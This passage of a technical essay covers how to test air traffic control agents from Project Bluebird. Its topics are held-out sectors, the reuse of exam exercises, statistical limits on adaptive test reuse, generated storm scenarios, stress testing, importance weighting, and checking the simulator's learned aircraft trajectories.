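One objection to holding out sectors is that it asks more of an agent than of a person. Under European Regulation 2015/340, which Britain kept after leaving the EU, a controller's licence carries endorsements naming the unit and the sectors, or groups of sectors, where the holder may work. A controller who moves to other sectors has to train there and pass an assessment before working alone. It seems unreasonable to reject an agent for failing to handle an unfamiliar sector without training when nobody expects an experienced controller to do so.

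The objection is right for an agent that will work in only one sector, because its memory of that sector is useful local knowledge. The right test is a forward split within that sector, and a poor score in another sector would not be a reason to keep the agent out of its own.

Still, the test is useful. A human controller's endorsement adds local knowledge to general skills already shown in training, and testing an agent in a new sector helps check whether it has such skills. Sectors also change, and an agent that relied on memory could fail in a familiar sector after its routes are redesigned. Staff also merge and split sectors during the day, so even an agent that works only one group of sectors may face a combination that is rare in its training data.

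If every London sector needed its own agent, developers would have to train, test and update 32 of them. A general agent that adapts quickly would take less work, and its training would resemble a human controller's. Developers could train it on other sectors, give it 0, 10, 30 or 100 days of traffic from the new sector, and test each version on the same later days. If the score levels off after 30 days of traffic, the agent needs roughly that much local practice.

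The right split therefore depends on the claim:

| Claim | Training traffic | Test traffic |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can work in sector A | Sector A up to a chosen date | Sector A after that date |
| It can learn a new sector quickly | Other sectors, then some days from sector A | Later days in sector A |
| It can work in any London sector | Most London sectors | The remaining sectors, on other dates |
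| It can work in another country | London sectors | Sectors in that country, on other dates |

The third and fourth claims need several held-out sectors, just as a claim about winter needs several winters.

### Introducing a tool region by region

An organisation that introduces a system gradually can treat each new region as a further test. The FAA's SMART tool is a recent example of a gradual rollout, although it does a different job from the agents described here. It predicts congestion and recommends schedules and routes, while controllers remain responsible for separating aircraft. The FAA launched it around Washington on 21 September 2026. It then added centres in Atlanta, Jacksonville and Miami, according to Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026), and on 10 November it announced that it would extend the tool to all 22 en route centres.

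To use such a rollout as a test, an operator would freeze the system before each step, state the performance it expected in the new region and publish the result before moving on. The FAA said SMART had helped reroute 180 flights and saved them an average of 10 minutes each (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*). These combined figures don't show whether the tool worked as well in Miami as in Washington.

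In October, more than two dozen members of Congress had asked the FAA to suspend the tool until the agency answered questions about safety, training and oversight. They also wanted details of a planned 90-day evaluation and of the standards SMART had to meet before it went nationwide. The FAA announced the national extension 50 days after the launch. According to Ryan, the announcement did not address the questions about testing and training.

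## Training exercises, final exams and the repeated use of a test set

NATS trains new air traffic controllers on one set of simulator exercises and examines them on another, and Project Bluebird uses both sets for its agents. The project has examined one agent twice, revising it in between, which raises the question of how often developers can use a test before they start designing for it.

### From trainee controllers to agents

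New trainees at NATS take a five-month basic course. Alongside their lessons, they work through "formative" simulator exercises of increasing difficulty with an instructor's guidance, and then take "summative" exercises they have not seen before. Both kinds take place in Medway, a fictional sector NATS designed to resemble a range of en route airspace. Trainees who pass go on to more advanced training and do not yet control real aircraft.

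The project has rebuilt the exercises in its digital twin. Agents can run the formatives at will, while the summatives serve as a hidden test set, according to Carvell and colleagues' paper on human-in-the-loop testing. Pepper and colleagues report that there are 31 formatives, and Keane and colleagues report that there are 12 versions of the assessment that trainees may face. Each agent's exam has consisted of three 30-minute runs.

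This split tests an agent on new scenarios in a familiar sector. NATS's training specialists wrote both sets to develop and examine the same skills, so the test is closer to interpolation than to extrapolation. The college's simulator lacks the random variation in aircraft performance that the twin adds in real sectors. An agent that issues the same clearances at the same moments should therefore get the same result every time, which makes it easier to fit an agent to a single exercise.

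### The trials of January and August 2025

Trainees must master six competencies. An instructor watches each run, grades each competency on a four-level scale and writes a report giving reasons. A certified assessor then considers the three reports together and rates each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate must be satisfactory in every competency to pass. There is no fixed pass mark. A small, isolated error is unlikely to fail a candidate, but a pattern of errors may. The project leaves out the communication and human factors competencies, partly because its agents send instructions to the simulator as data instead of speaking to pilots.

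The project examined two agents. Hawk follows a decision tree of rules, which its developers based on interviews with experts, training materials and instructors' comments on its formative runs. Falcon represents each flight as a series of waypoints and levels, then uses an evolutionary algorithm to search for safe, efficient routes to the agreed exits.

| Agent and exam | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
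|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Hawk, January | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Hawk, August | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory |

Falcon did well on coordination because its developers required every plan to meet the agreed exit conditions. Pepper and colleagues describe the revised Hawk as close to a passing grade. It failed only one competency, but that competency is the most important. Project Bluebird had published no later round by early December 2026.

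Neither agent is strictly a learned controller, because no training algorithm fitted its behaviour to the formatives. Instead, the developers watched the agents and changed their design. Hidden exercises are still necessary, since a developer can write a rule that works for only one awkward climb. But the results are a poor guide to how an agent trained by reinforcement learning would perform, because it could pick up details of the 31 formatives that no engineer would think to write into a rule.

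The project has built five mature agents, including some that use reinforcement learning, but has published exam results only for Hawk and Falcon. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a teaching case, describes a reinforcement learning agent that has passed the exam, but the case is set in an imagined future. The project also plans to examine Mallard, which Kent and colleagues are developing. Mallard chooses from a ranked list of experts' strategies and simulates each solution before using it, so its exam will again test a largely hand-made design.

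### Faults that the metrics missed

Neither agent lost separation in the runs that the assessors' comments describe, so both would have received full marks for safety on a test that counted only losses of separation. But the assessors found several situations in which Falcon had not ensured separation in the fail-safe way instructors expect, and they noted six such failures by Hawk. They also noted that Hawk issued one unsafe clearance and gave headings only afterwards.

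Carvell and colleagues use cases like these to argue that numerical scores cannot replace expert assessors. A controller has to balance safety, efficiency and orderliness, and the right balance depends on the situation. Developers can also learn what to fix from the written reports, but not from a score of 70 alone.

Some of these faults can be measured once an expert has pointed them out. The twin already has a "technical safety" metric, which projects each aircraft forward with wide margins for uncertainty and checks that separation would hold without further instructions. The project plans to turn more of the experts' judgements into numerical objectives. But developers will then optimise their agents for those objectives, and an agent may learn to score well on them without controlling traffic well, so experts would still be needed for the final exam.

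The assessors may also mark down a method only because it is unfamiliar. In January, Hawk scored higher than Falcon for controlling, which Carvell and colleagues attribute to Hawk's rules. These came partly from experts and so produced techniques that instructors recognised. Falcon tends to choose highly optimised paths over orderly, repeatable ones. That is a fault if a person has to supervise the agent or take over from it, but it would matter less if the agent worked alone.

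### When the exam becomes development data

In January, the assessor reported that three aircraft under Hawk's control had missed their exit levels, one by enough to involve two sectors above. Hawk's plans also seemed short-term. Its developers responded by giving exit levels more priority and changing the logic so that Hawk would find conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance. In August, every aircraft reached its agreed exit level, and the assessor noted that Hawk consistently planned ahead.

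Correcting faults in this way is good engineering, and human trainees learn from feedback too, but the January exercises had now shaped the agent and were no longer held out. Carvell and colleagues do not say whether the August exam used them again. It probably did, because their simulator checks cover "the 3 summative exercises used to assess the agents" and each round had three runs, though the phrase could refer to only one round.

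To fix the three missed exit levels, one developer might write a general rule to start climbs earlier when crossing traffic could block them. Another might adjust a threshold until those three aircraft reached their levels. Both agents would do equally well on the January exercises, and it would take new exercises to tell them apart.

If the exercises were the same, Hawk's three satisfactory grades show that its developers could correct faults an assessor had described to them. Those grades are weaker evidence of how Hawk would do on another version of the exam. The safety grade is easier to interpret because it was still unsatisfactory despite any help from the repetition.

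Developers can measure the effect of repetition by running the old and new versions of an agent on both the old exercises and fresh ones. Suppose the old version handles 70% of flights correctly on each set, while the new version handles 90% on the old exercises and 82% on the fresh ones. The revision then improves performance on new traffic by about 12 points, and the other 8 points gained on the old exercises come from fitting the agent to them. Instructors should grade recordings of these runs without knowing which version they are watching.

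### How quickly a test set wears out

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains why the usual statistics fail when developers reuse a test. If developers choose 20 agents in advance and report the best, a simple correction accounts for the number of tests. That correction no longer works if each result influences the design of the next agent.

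One of their arguments relies on counting the different agents that the feedback could have produced. An agent's score is the share of n independent test scenarios that it handles correctly. If the agent is chosen in advance, the probability that its score is wrong by more than t is at most 2 × exp(−2nt²), by Hoeffding's inequality. With 1,000 scenarios, the score is within 4.3 percentage points of the agent's true success rate with at least 95% confidence.

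Now suppose that the developers revise the agent after each of k pass-or-fail results. There are 2ᵏ possible sequences of results, and each could lead to a different final agent. A guarantee for the final agent has to cover all of them:

probability of an error above t ≤ 2ᵏ × 2 × exp(−2nt²).

After 20 results, the margin grows from 4.3 points to 9.4. Written feedback contains far more information than a pass or fail. A 125-character comment takes up 1,000 bits in ordinary computer text, and setting k = 1,000 in the formula gives a margin of 59 points, which is too wide to be useful. So the detailed reports that help developers most also do the most to make the exam unreliable for reuse. But these are worst-case limits, and developers who fix general faults should do much better.

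Dwork and colleagues also propose an algorithm, Thresholdout, for reusing a test set safely. It compares an agent's training and held-out scores. If the two are close, the developers learn only that. Otherwise, they receive the held-out score with random noise added. The number of checks Thresholdout can support grows exponentially with the number of held-out scenarios, as long as the developers do not overfit too often.

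Thresholdout assumes that the scenarios are independent draws from one distribution. Half-hours from the same day are not independent, and three exam exercises are far too few. Scores on a new season or sector will also often differ from training scores even without overfitting, and each difference counts towards the limit. To avoid this, developers would need to replace the training score with one from a validation set of the same kind as the test set.

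Even with such methods, answering more questions requires more data. The efficient algorithm in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) needs a number of samples that grows with the square root of the number of questions, so answering four times as many questions takes about twice as many samples.

In image recognition, reusing test sets has done less harm than it could in theory. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled images whose original test sets researchers had reused for years. The new sets were built by closely following the original method. Models were significantly less accurate on them, but the models' ranking stayed almost exactly the same.

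If reuse had caused the drop, the later models should have lost more, since their designers had more opportunity to adapt them to the old tests. Instead they lost less, as each point gained on the old test brought more than a point on the new one. The paper concludes that the new images were probably slightly harder. The 2020 comparison of old and new reading tests for question-answering models also found no evidence of overfitting from reuse.

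That is reassuring for large test sets, but it may not apply to a small exam. ImageNet's test set contains tens of thousands of images, so adapting a model to a few of them hardly changes its score. In an exam with three exercises, correcting how the controller handles three aircraft may be enough to change a grade.

### Keeping a final exam unseen

The simplest remedy is to use a new exam for each round. If each of the 12 assessment versions is a single exercise, there are enough for four rounds of three exercises. But Keane and colleagues want agents assessed on all 12, and using them all at once would leave no unseen exercises for the next round. NATS could write more versions, or the project could use some of the existing ones as mock exams with full reports and save the rest for a final. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) recommends a similar split for scientists, who would explore one set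 of data freely and use the other only to confirm a finding before publication.

A final exam can also reveal a dangerous fault. The assessor should then tell the developers about it, and that exercise should become part of the mock exams.

Exercises need to be hidden from an agent's designers as well as from the agent. Project staff had to rebuild the summatives in the twin and check some of the simulated aircraft by hand, and Carvell and colleagues describe no rule that stops those staff from advising on an agent's design. A separate organiser, such as the training college, could hold the exercises, run each submitted agent and return only its grades.

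This will become more important if outside teams join. NATS's exercises are proprietary, so the project plans to release an open sector with its own scenarios. Researchers could then compare agents on the same traffic, but anyone could train on the published scenarios, so the organiser would need to keep others unpublished for testing.

The organiser can also limit attempts. A limit on failures may work better than a limit on checks, because developers learn little from an expected pass. If developers may run up to 100 pass-or-fail checks but the organiser retires the test set after the second failure, only 5,051 sequences of results are possible. With 1,000 scenarios, the margin is then 7.8 points, narrower than after 20 checks with no limit on failures. Either way, developers should publish the number of attempts along with the final grade.

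Even with these measures, three runs in Medway would not be a broad test. Each round covers 90 minutes of control in one artificial sector, where the exit agreements are fixed in advance and the project can switch off the wind if an agent cannot handle it. Examiners can judge a trainee from so little evidence partly because instructors have watched that person for months and know how people tend to fail. Agents may fail in less familiar ways, as the racing drones did when they crashed after researchers added one gate.

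Keane and colleagues want agents to meet the same standards in real sectors, including London Middle and London Upper. Karp and Iannotta report that the Alan Turing Institute called the results of early trials on recorded London Middle traffic "promising", though they give no grades. Real sectors produce new test material every day, so developers who test on them have little reason to repeat an exam. But ordinary traffic may go for hours without the kinds of conflict that an examiner can fit into 30 minutes.

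## Generating storms and other rare events

A split can only divide the events in the recording. Suppose thunderstorms block a sector's main route on three afternoons a year. Ten years of records would contain 30 such afternoons, and an 80:20 split would leave six for the test. An agent that mishandles one storm in ten would have a 53% chance of handling all six correctly. A radio failure during a storm may not appear in that sector's records at all.

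Project Bluebird's records may contain even fewer emergencies than the real airspace, because Keane and colleagues prefer to leave out emergency, military and police aircraft. Developers who want to test an agent on rare events therefore have to generate them.

### Four ways to make a rare event

Developers can place the rain, cloud and wind recorded on a stormy afternoon over another day's traffic, and shift them so that the storm crosses a busy route. Some of the data are already in the twin. Pepper and colleagues describe an overlay that combines live traffic with rainfall, cloud cover and the energy available for thunderstorms. Pairing 30 storms with 300 ordinary days gives 9,000 scenarios but only 30 different storms, so every scenario that uses the same storm should go into the same set.

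The traffic in a transplant is realistic only if the storm was unexpected. When forecasters expect a storm, airlines and traffic managers change their plans before the aircraft reach the sector, and an ordinary day's traffic doesn't include those changes. *Collaborative Decision-Making and Optimal Utilization of Pathfinding Flights during Convective Weather* (2026) describes two American tools for this kind of planning. One lets airlines submit alternative routes when demand is likely to exceed capacity, and the other forecasts when departure routes will be open.

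Developers can also simulate storm cells, choosing where each one forms, how it moves, and how it grows and decays. A simple cell has the radius

r(t) = R × sin(π(t − t₀)/L),

where t₀ is the time it forms, L is its lifetime and R is its largest radius. With R = 10 nautical miles and L = 60 minutes, the radius is 5 miles after 10 minutes and 10 miles after 30. At 25 knots, the cell travels 25 miles before it disappears. This method gives the most control, because developers can move the cell 5 miles at a time and see where the agent begins to fail. But real storms are irregular, merge with each other and produce new cells at their edges.

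A learned weather model, trained on past weather, can produce more natural shapes with matching winds, but many of these models are too coarse for a single sector. FourCastNet, for example, uses a quarter-degree grid, or 15 nautical miles from north to south, and advances six hours at a time, so the cell above would form and vanish between two steps. STRATA, the model from Hu and colleagues' seasonal test, advances in 10-minute steps, which is much closer to what an air traffic scenario needs. Physics-based models are another source. *NWP-based deep learning for tropical cyclone intensity prediction* (2025) uses them to produce detailed examples of extreme weather for training AI models.

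Events that don't depend on the weather are easier to script. For a radio failure, developers choose an aircraft and a time, after which the aircraft ignores new clearances and follows the published procedure. This tests whether the agent works in the fail-safe way instructors expect, because it can no longer correct an unsafe clearance. Keane and colleagues say that NATS's training exercises already include radio failures. For other scenarios in the twin, staff still have to set up radio failures, cabin decompressions and airspace incursions by hand, according to Pepper and colleagues.

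### One storm, step by step

A storm scenario needs more than a picture of a storm on the agent's display. In an invented example, an aircraft flies at 450 knots towards a storm cell that has grown across its route.

1. Create the true storm. The generator decides where the cell forms and how it develops, and hides this from the agent.

2. Mark the blocked area. The cell has a radius of 10 nautical miles and this pilot wants to stay at least 5 miles outside it, so the aircraft has to avoid a circle with a radius of 15 miles. Other pilots keep different distances, and some aircraft can fly over a low storm, so the area also needs a top.

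3. Make the forecast. The generator takes the true storm and adds errors, for example by moving it 8 miles and delaying it by 10 minutes. The agent sees only this version, plus whatever radar would show. The twin already treats wind this way. The errors should be as large as those in real forecasts, or the agent may learn to send aircraft through gaps that it could not rely on in service.

4. Let the pilots respond. A pilot who sees the storm on the aircraft's own radar asks to turn. From 60 miles before the centre, a turn of about 14 degrees is enough to clear the circle, since arcsin(15/60) = 14.5°. From 30 miles it takes 30 degrees. The aircraft flies those 30 miles in four minutes, so an agent that answers four minutes late has to allow twice the turn. A pilot should also refuse a heading into the storm. The pilot model that Pepper and colleagues describe can delay or misinterpret an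 instruction, but a storm scenario needs one that can make requests and refuse clearances too.

5. Adjust the surrounding traffic. Some replayed aircraft outside the simulated sector would otherwise fly straight through a transplanted storm. Developers can simulate the neighbouring sectors as well, or keep the storm well inside the boundary. Aircraft that have turned away may also miss their agreed exit points, so the agent needs a way to renegotiate them with the next sector.

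6. Check that a solution exists. If no controller could have kept the aircraft apart, the agent's failure says little about the agent. Keane and colleagues note that the twin does not yet support holding patterns, in which aircraft circle until the way is clear. Some storms that a human controller could handle by holding aircraft may therefore have no solution in the twin.

### Traffic written by language models

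A storm scenario also needs traffic that makes it difficult. Ten aircraft on parallel routes may all be able to turn the same way, but one crossing aircraft can block the turn. *AirTrafficGen* (Gould, De Ath and colleagues, 2025) used Project Bluebird's digital twin to show that large language models can produce such arrangements on request.

Their software first turns the sector into a graph that a language model can read. It places points 20 nautical miles apart along each route and merges waypoints that are closer than that. The graph keeps the length of each route and the places where routes meet, but drops minor bends. A fast aircraft moves one point every time step, and a slow one every two steps. At 450 knots a step lasts 2 minutes 40 seconds, so the standard scenario of 12 steps covers about half an hour.

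The prompt contains the graph, the rules of movement and a request, such as one for eight aircraft that do not interact. It also includes instructions to find where the routes cross, place the aircraft, then trace their movements and correct any mistakes. The model returns a list of each aircraft's entry time, route and speed, which the twin can run. For scenarios with climbs and descents, the list also includes each aircraft's entry and exit levels.

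Separate software then checks the result by counting the pairs of aircraft that interact, which means they are at the same point at the same time or swap points in one step. If the count is wrong, the software can identify the aircraft responsible and prompt the model for a new version. In one test with 30 aircraft, Gemini 2.5 Pro miscalculated when an aircraft would reach the end of its route and created three unwanted interactions. It corrected them after receiving this feedback.

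Gould and colleagues tested each model on ten artificial sectors, without feedback. These are the results of the two hardest requests:

| Model | Interacting pairs among 30 aircraft (target: none) | Average error when asked for five pairs among 10 aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Random placement | 28.4 | 2.58 |
| Kimi K2 | 20.8 | 1.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.9 | 1.70 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 0.80 |
| o3 | 0 | 0.30 |
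| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0 | 0.20 |

The experiments cost less than $150 in total. Keane and colleagues later reported that GPT-5 met every target once it received feedback, and they require any model the project uses to score perfectly on these tests.

The benchmark kept all aircraft at one level. Gould and colleagues showed climbs and descents only in examples, and left for future work a trial in which controllers judge the scenarios. The tests also measure only whether a model follows a request. Checking whether the traffic looks like real traffic requires a comparison with held-out records.

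AirTrafficGen did not include storms. Gould and colleagues left unexpected events to future work in August 2025, and Keane and colleagues still listed storms as future work in January 2026. Project Bluebird has since released *BluebirdATC*, an open-source version of its digital twin. The software's introductory page mentions artificial sectors and training environments but no storm generator.

*Edge Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2026), a survey, describes a current trend of using generators and digital twins to create more examples of rare events, including thunderstorms. *DiTSG* (2026) generates air traffic scenes with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic data step by step.

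A simple extension of AirTrafficGen would be to close some points of the graph for some time steps and reroute the aircraft that would have crossed them. However, a storm 20 miles wide would cover only about one point, and the graph could not show a 10-mile gap between two storm cells. The language model could still arrange the traffic while a separate program simulated the storm in detail.

### Extremes that the generator has never seen

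A generator that learns from ordinary weather may produce only ordinary weather. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this limit by leaving cyclones in a certain range of severity out of the training data. A gray swan is an extreme event that is physically possible but so rare that the training data contain no example.

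They trained FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015, leaving out every moment when pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals. This removed roughly all tropical cyclones in Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the scale, and a quarter of the data. They also trained a control version on a dataset of the same size that kept the strong cyclones. They trained five copies of each version to average out random variation in training.

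The test set was 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures below 970 hectopascals. The control version predicted their growth fairly well but somewhat underestimated their strength. The version trained without strong cyclones predicted pressures that barely fell below 980 hectopascals. When it started from a cyclone stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken.

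Average scores did not reveal this failure. Both versions were about equally accurate for global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones. The failing version's training data also included low pressure, because storms outside the tropics often reach it. But different physical processes drive those storms, and the relationship between pressure and wind is different. A developer who checked only the range of pressures in the training data would have wrongly concluded that it covered the test.

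The model did much better when the researchers removed only one ocean's strong cyclones from the training data. It had evidently learned something about cyclones in the North Atlantic from those in the western Pacific, and vice versa. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* applies a similar idea to AI forecasts of Dubai's record rainfall in 2024. For a British storm generator, this suggests training on thunderstorms from other regions where they form in the same way, and keeping Britain's few severe ones for testing.

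Generating storms is easier in one respect than the forecasting FourCastNet did, because generated storms need to be plausible but don't have to match a particular day. Sun and colleagues still expect the same weakness in models that produce long artificial weather records. They wrote that nobody had yet shown that generative models could create physically realistic extremes beyond those in their training data.

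Newer models forecast cyclones better. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared recent AI models with the European weather centre's physics-based forecasts. They scored 41 cyclones from 2025, and Google DeepMind's FGN predicted storm positions better than the physics-based forecasts for about 90% of them. But FGN and GenCast, another AI model, still tended to underestimate the strongest winds. Nobody had removed strong cyclones from these models' training data, so the improvement does not show that they can extrapolate.

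WeatherNext Cyclones was trained on a dedicated cyclone database as well as general weather data. According to *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, it predicts intensity better than specialised physics-based models. This fits the finding of Sun and colleagues, because the improvement came from giving the model more information about the rare event.

Another approach starts from a real storm and makes it worse. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, searched for small changes in the starting weather that would send Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, towards the American coast. They used a weather model that let them calculate how each change in the starting conditions affects the outcome, then adjusted the conditions step by step. The altered storm followed a path like that of Hurricane Sandy in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20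 hectopascals lower. They obtained similar results from four other hurricanes.

If the model is detailed enough, the same method could change the starting conditions of a recorded thunderstorm that missed a London route so that it blocks the route. Developers should then run the altered conditions through a separate physics-based model, because the search may have relied on an error in the first one.

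### Holding out the generator

Generated scenarios have regularities that come from the generator. If every artificial storm lasts an hour, an agent trained on them may learn to delay aircraft for an hour instead of sending them around the storm. It will do equally well on new storms from the same generator, so testing on those storms will not reveal the problem.

To expose it, developers can hold out one of three things:

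| Held out | Training | Test | What a drop in performance may reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of settings | Storms lasting 30–60 minutes | Storms lasting 90–120 minutes | The agent relies on storms ending soon |
| Event type | Storms and radio failures | Airspace incursions | The agent learned fixed responses instead of keeping safe options open |
| Generator | Simulated circular cells | Transplanted recorded storms | The agent relies on artefacts of the simulation |

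Holding out the generator is the most useful of these when the claim is about real storms. When few storms have been recorded, it makes sense to train on artificial ones and save the recorded ones for the test. The training and test traffic should also come from different sources. If GPT-5 arranged the aircraft in both sets, the test could share traffic patterns with the training data even though the storms are different. A drop in performance can also mean that the test storms are harder, so the developers still need a reference controller for comparison.

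Driving companies use world models to address this problem. These are learned simulators that generate what a car's sensors would record. Waymo announced one in February 2026, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It can produce matching camera and laser-scanner data for scenes Waymo's cars have rarely or never encountered, such as a tornado or snow on the Golden Gate Bridge.

A snowy image tests whether the car recognises the road, but it doesn't test the car's driving unless the simulator also reduces the tyres' grip. Similarly, an air traffic agent can pass a test with a storm on its display and still be unprepared for pilots who refuse its clearances because of a storm. Because world models also learn from recordings, the result from Sun and colleagues is a reason to check the models' most extreme scenes with particular care.

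### Searching for failures

If an agent fails in one of every 10,000 scenarios, developers who generate scenarios at random will run about 10,000 for each failure they find. They can find failures sooner by letting an algorithm choose the scenarios.

Adaptive stress testing is a well-known method of this kind. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to test ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when a collision threatens. Their simulator normally drew events such as the pilots' responses at random. In the stress test, a search algorithm controlled those draws. It received a reward for bringing two aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and a penalty for using improbable events to do so. In effect, it looked for the sequence of events x₁ to x_T that

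maximises log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(x_T), provided that the system fails.

The probabilities keep the search realistic. Without them, it would simply make every pilot ignore every instruction.

For a storm scenario, the search could control the error in the forecast, the cell's growth and the pilots' delays. Suppose these vary independently and normally. One failure occurs when the forecast error is three standard deviations from average and the other two are average. Another occurs when all three are 1.5 standard deviations from average. Relative to the case where all three are average, the probability densities of these failures are exp(−3²/2) = 0.011 and exp(−3 × 1.5²/2) = 0.034. The three moderate problems together are therefore about three times as likely as the single large one, although a developer writing scenarios by hand might think only of the large error.

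The search needs a definition of failure that a computer can check, so it can find losses of separation or moments when the fail-safe condition no longer holds, but not a plan that an instructor would call disorderly. Keane and colleagues mention searching for failure modes as extra evidence for a future operational use of the twin, not as part of the current plan.

Failures found by a search are also a poor basis for comparing agents, because the algorithm adapts to the agent it is testing. A revised agent may pass every old case and still fail in similar new ones. Developers should treat these cases as development data and run a fresh search on each new version. A search that finds no failures does not prove that an agent is safe, since the algorithm may have missed them.

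Weather researchers use a related method called rare-event sampling. They run many copies of a physics-based simulation. At regular intervals, they stop the runs heading for ordinary weather and make slightly altered copies of those heading for an extreme. Sun and colleagues suggest using a fast AI model to guess which runs are likely to produce an extreme, and *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) combines an AI model with PlaSim, a physics-based climate model. Because the algorithm records how often it copied each run, it can also estimate how likely the extreme is.

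### From generated cases to an operational rate

A test set with many storms is good for finding weaknesses, but its overall failure rate says little about normal service. Suppose storms affect a sector in 2% of hours, and the agent fails in 5% of stormy hours and 0.1% of other hours. The true failure rate is

0.02 × 5% + 0.98 × 0.1% = 0.198%,

or about one hour in 500. If half the hours in the test set are stormy, the test shows

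0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 0.1% = 2.55%,

which is almost 13 times too high.

Importance sampling corrects for this. Developers deliberately draw more of the cases that matter, then give each case a weight to undo the change. If a scenario c has probability p(c) in service and q(c) in the test set, its weight is p(c)/q(c), and the estimated failure rate is

(1/n) × the sum of p(cᵢ)/q(cᵢ) over the scenarios in which the agent failed,

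where n is the number of scenarios. In the half-storm test, each stormy hour has a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 and each ordinary hour has a weight of 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. With 10,000 hours, the agent would fail in about 250 stormy hours and 5 ordinary ones. The estimate is (250 × 0.04 + 5 × 1.96)/10,000, which is again 0.198%.

Adding storms does not necessarily make the overall estimate more precise. With 10,000 hours in natural proportions, only about 200 are stormy, so the standard error of the failure rate in storms is 1.5 percentage points. The half-storm set reduces that to 0.3 points. But the standard error of the overall rate is about 0.044 points for both sets, because the half-storm set has fewer ordinary hours, and failures in those hours make up half of the true overall rate. In this example, the best share of stormy hours for estimating the overall rate is about 12%, which lowers its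 standard error to 0.035 points. A larger share suits developers who mainly want to know how the agent handles storms.

The weights are only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate them. If storms really affect 3% of hours, the failure rate is 0.247% instead of 0.198%. Suppose also that half the generated storms are severe but only a tenth of real ones are, and that the agent fails in 9% of severe storms and 1% of mild ones. Its failure rate in storms is then 5% in the test but 1.8% in reality. Developers therefore need weights for severity as well as for the presence of a storm, and they have to estimate them from the same short records that led them to generate storms.

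Weighting cannot correct for cases that the generator never produces. For example, if the generator cannot produce merging storms, q(c) is zero for all of them, and the estimate omits any controller failures in those storms, however many scenarios the developers run.

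## Testing the simulator on data it was not fitted to

A held-out scenario is a fair test only if the simulator moves aircraft roughly as real ones would. Project Bluebird's digital twin learned part of that behaviour from recorded flights, so developers have to check what the twin's own training data include.

If developers fit the simulator to flights from the test period, information about that period reaches the agent during training. For example, an agent that has never trained on winter traffic may still have trained with simulated aircraft that climb as they do in winter. If developers leave those flights out, the simulated aircraft may behave unrealistically in the test, and the agent may score higher or lower than it would with realistic aircraft.

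Variation matters as well as the average. *Conditioning Aircraft Trajectory Prediction on Meteorological Data* (Hodgkin, Pepper and Thomas, 2026) shows 50 real climbs by Boeing 737-800s, in which the time to reach 30,000 feet had a standard deviation of 55.5 seconds. Suppose an agent needs such an aircraft to reach that height by a set time and allows 90 seconds more than the average climb takes. If climb times follow a normal distribution, the aircraft will be late in about 5% of cases. The same decision would make it late in only 2% of cases in a simulator with a standard deviation of 45 seconds, and in 10% in one with a standard deviation of 70 seconds.

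### How the trajectory model works

The twin's model starts from the Base of Aircraft Data (BADA), a performance model that Eurocontrol maintains. Leaving out a correction for temperature, BADA calculates an aircraft's rate of climb or descent as

(thrust − drag) × true airspeed / (mass × g) × f,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and f is the share of energy that goes into changing height instead of speed. BADA gives one answer for each aircraft type and starting level, whereas real flights vary.

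Project Bluebird replaced BADA's thrust and airspeed terms for climbs, and its drag and airspeed terms for descents, with learned ones. In *Probabilistic Simulation of Aircraft Descent via a Hybrid Physics-Data Approach*, Hodgkin, Pepper and Thomas (2025) fitted the descents by taking each flight's height, speed and rate of descent from radar data, then solving BADA's equation for the drag that would have produced that descent. They kept the mass at BADA's standard value, so the inferred drag also makes up for errors in mass.

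This gives a curve of drag against height for each flight. The researchers approximated each curve as an average plus a weighted sum of standard shapes:

D(h) = μ(h) + α₁φ₁(h) + α₂φ₂(h) + … + αₙφₙ(h).

Here μ is the average curve for the aircraft type, the φ terms are the shapes, and the weights α vary by flight. For the 737-800, the researchers used 13 shapes for drag and 2 for airspeed, enough to explain 80% of the variation in each. To generate a new flight, the twin draws 15 weights from a distribution fitted to past flights and solves BADA's equation with the resulting curves. Setting all the weights to zero gives an average prediction, which agents can use for planning.

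The simplest version of the model, a normal distribution over 15 weights, has 135 parameters and was fitted to 32,808 descents, so it cannot memorise individual flights. But it can capture how fast aircraft typically descended in a given period and how much this varied. Including one test day in the simulator's training data therefore matters little, but a whole test season could matter a good deal.

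The fitted model also depends on its season in less obvious ways. The researchers set BADA's temperature correction to zero, so any effect of that summer's air on descent rates became part of the learned drag. If developers turned the correction on for a winter scenario, it would adjust for the difference from a standard atmosphere, but the summer's effect would remain in the drag. The model also discards any generated curve that goes below 95% of the lowest training value at that height or above 105% of the highest, so it can never produce a winter descent well outside the summer's range.

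### The evidence for descending 737-800s

Hodgkin and colleagues used 41,011 descents by 737-800s from July to September 2019, training on 80% and testing on the other 20%. They compared generated and held-out flights by the time each took to descend to 15,000 feet, the lowest height in the model.

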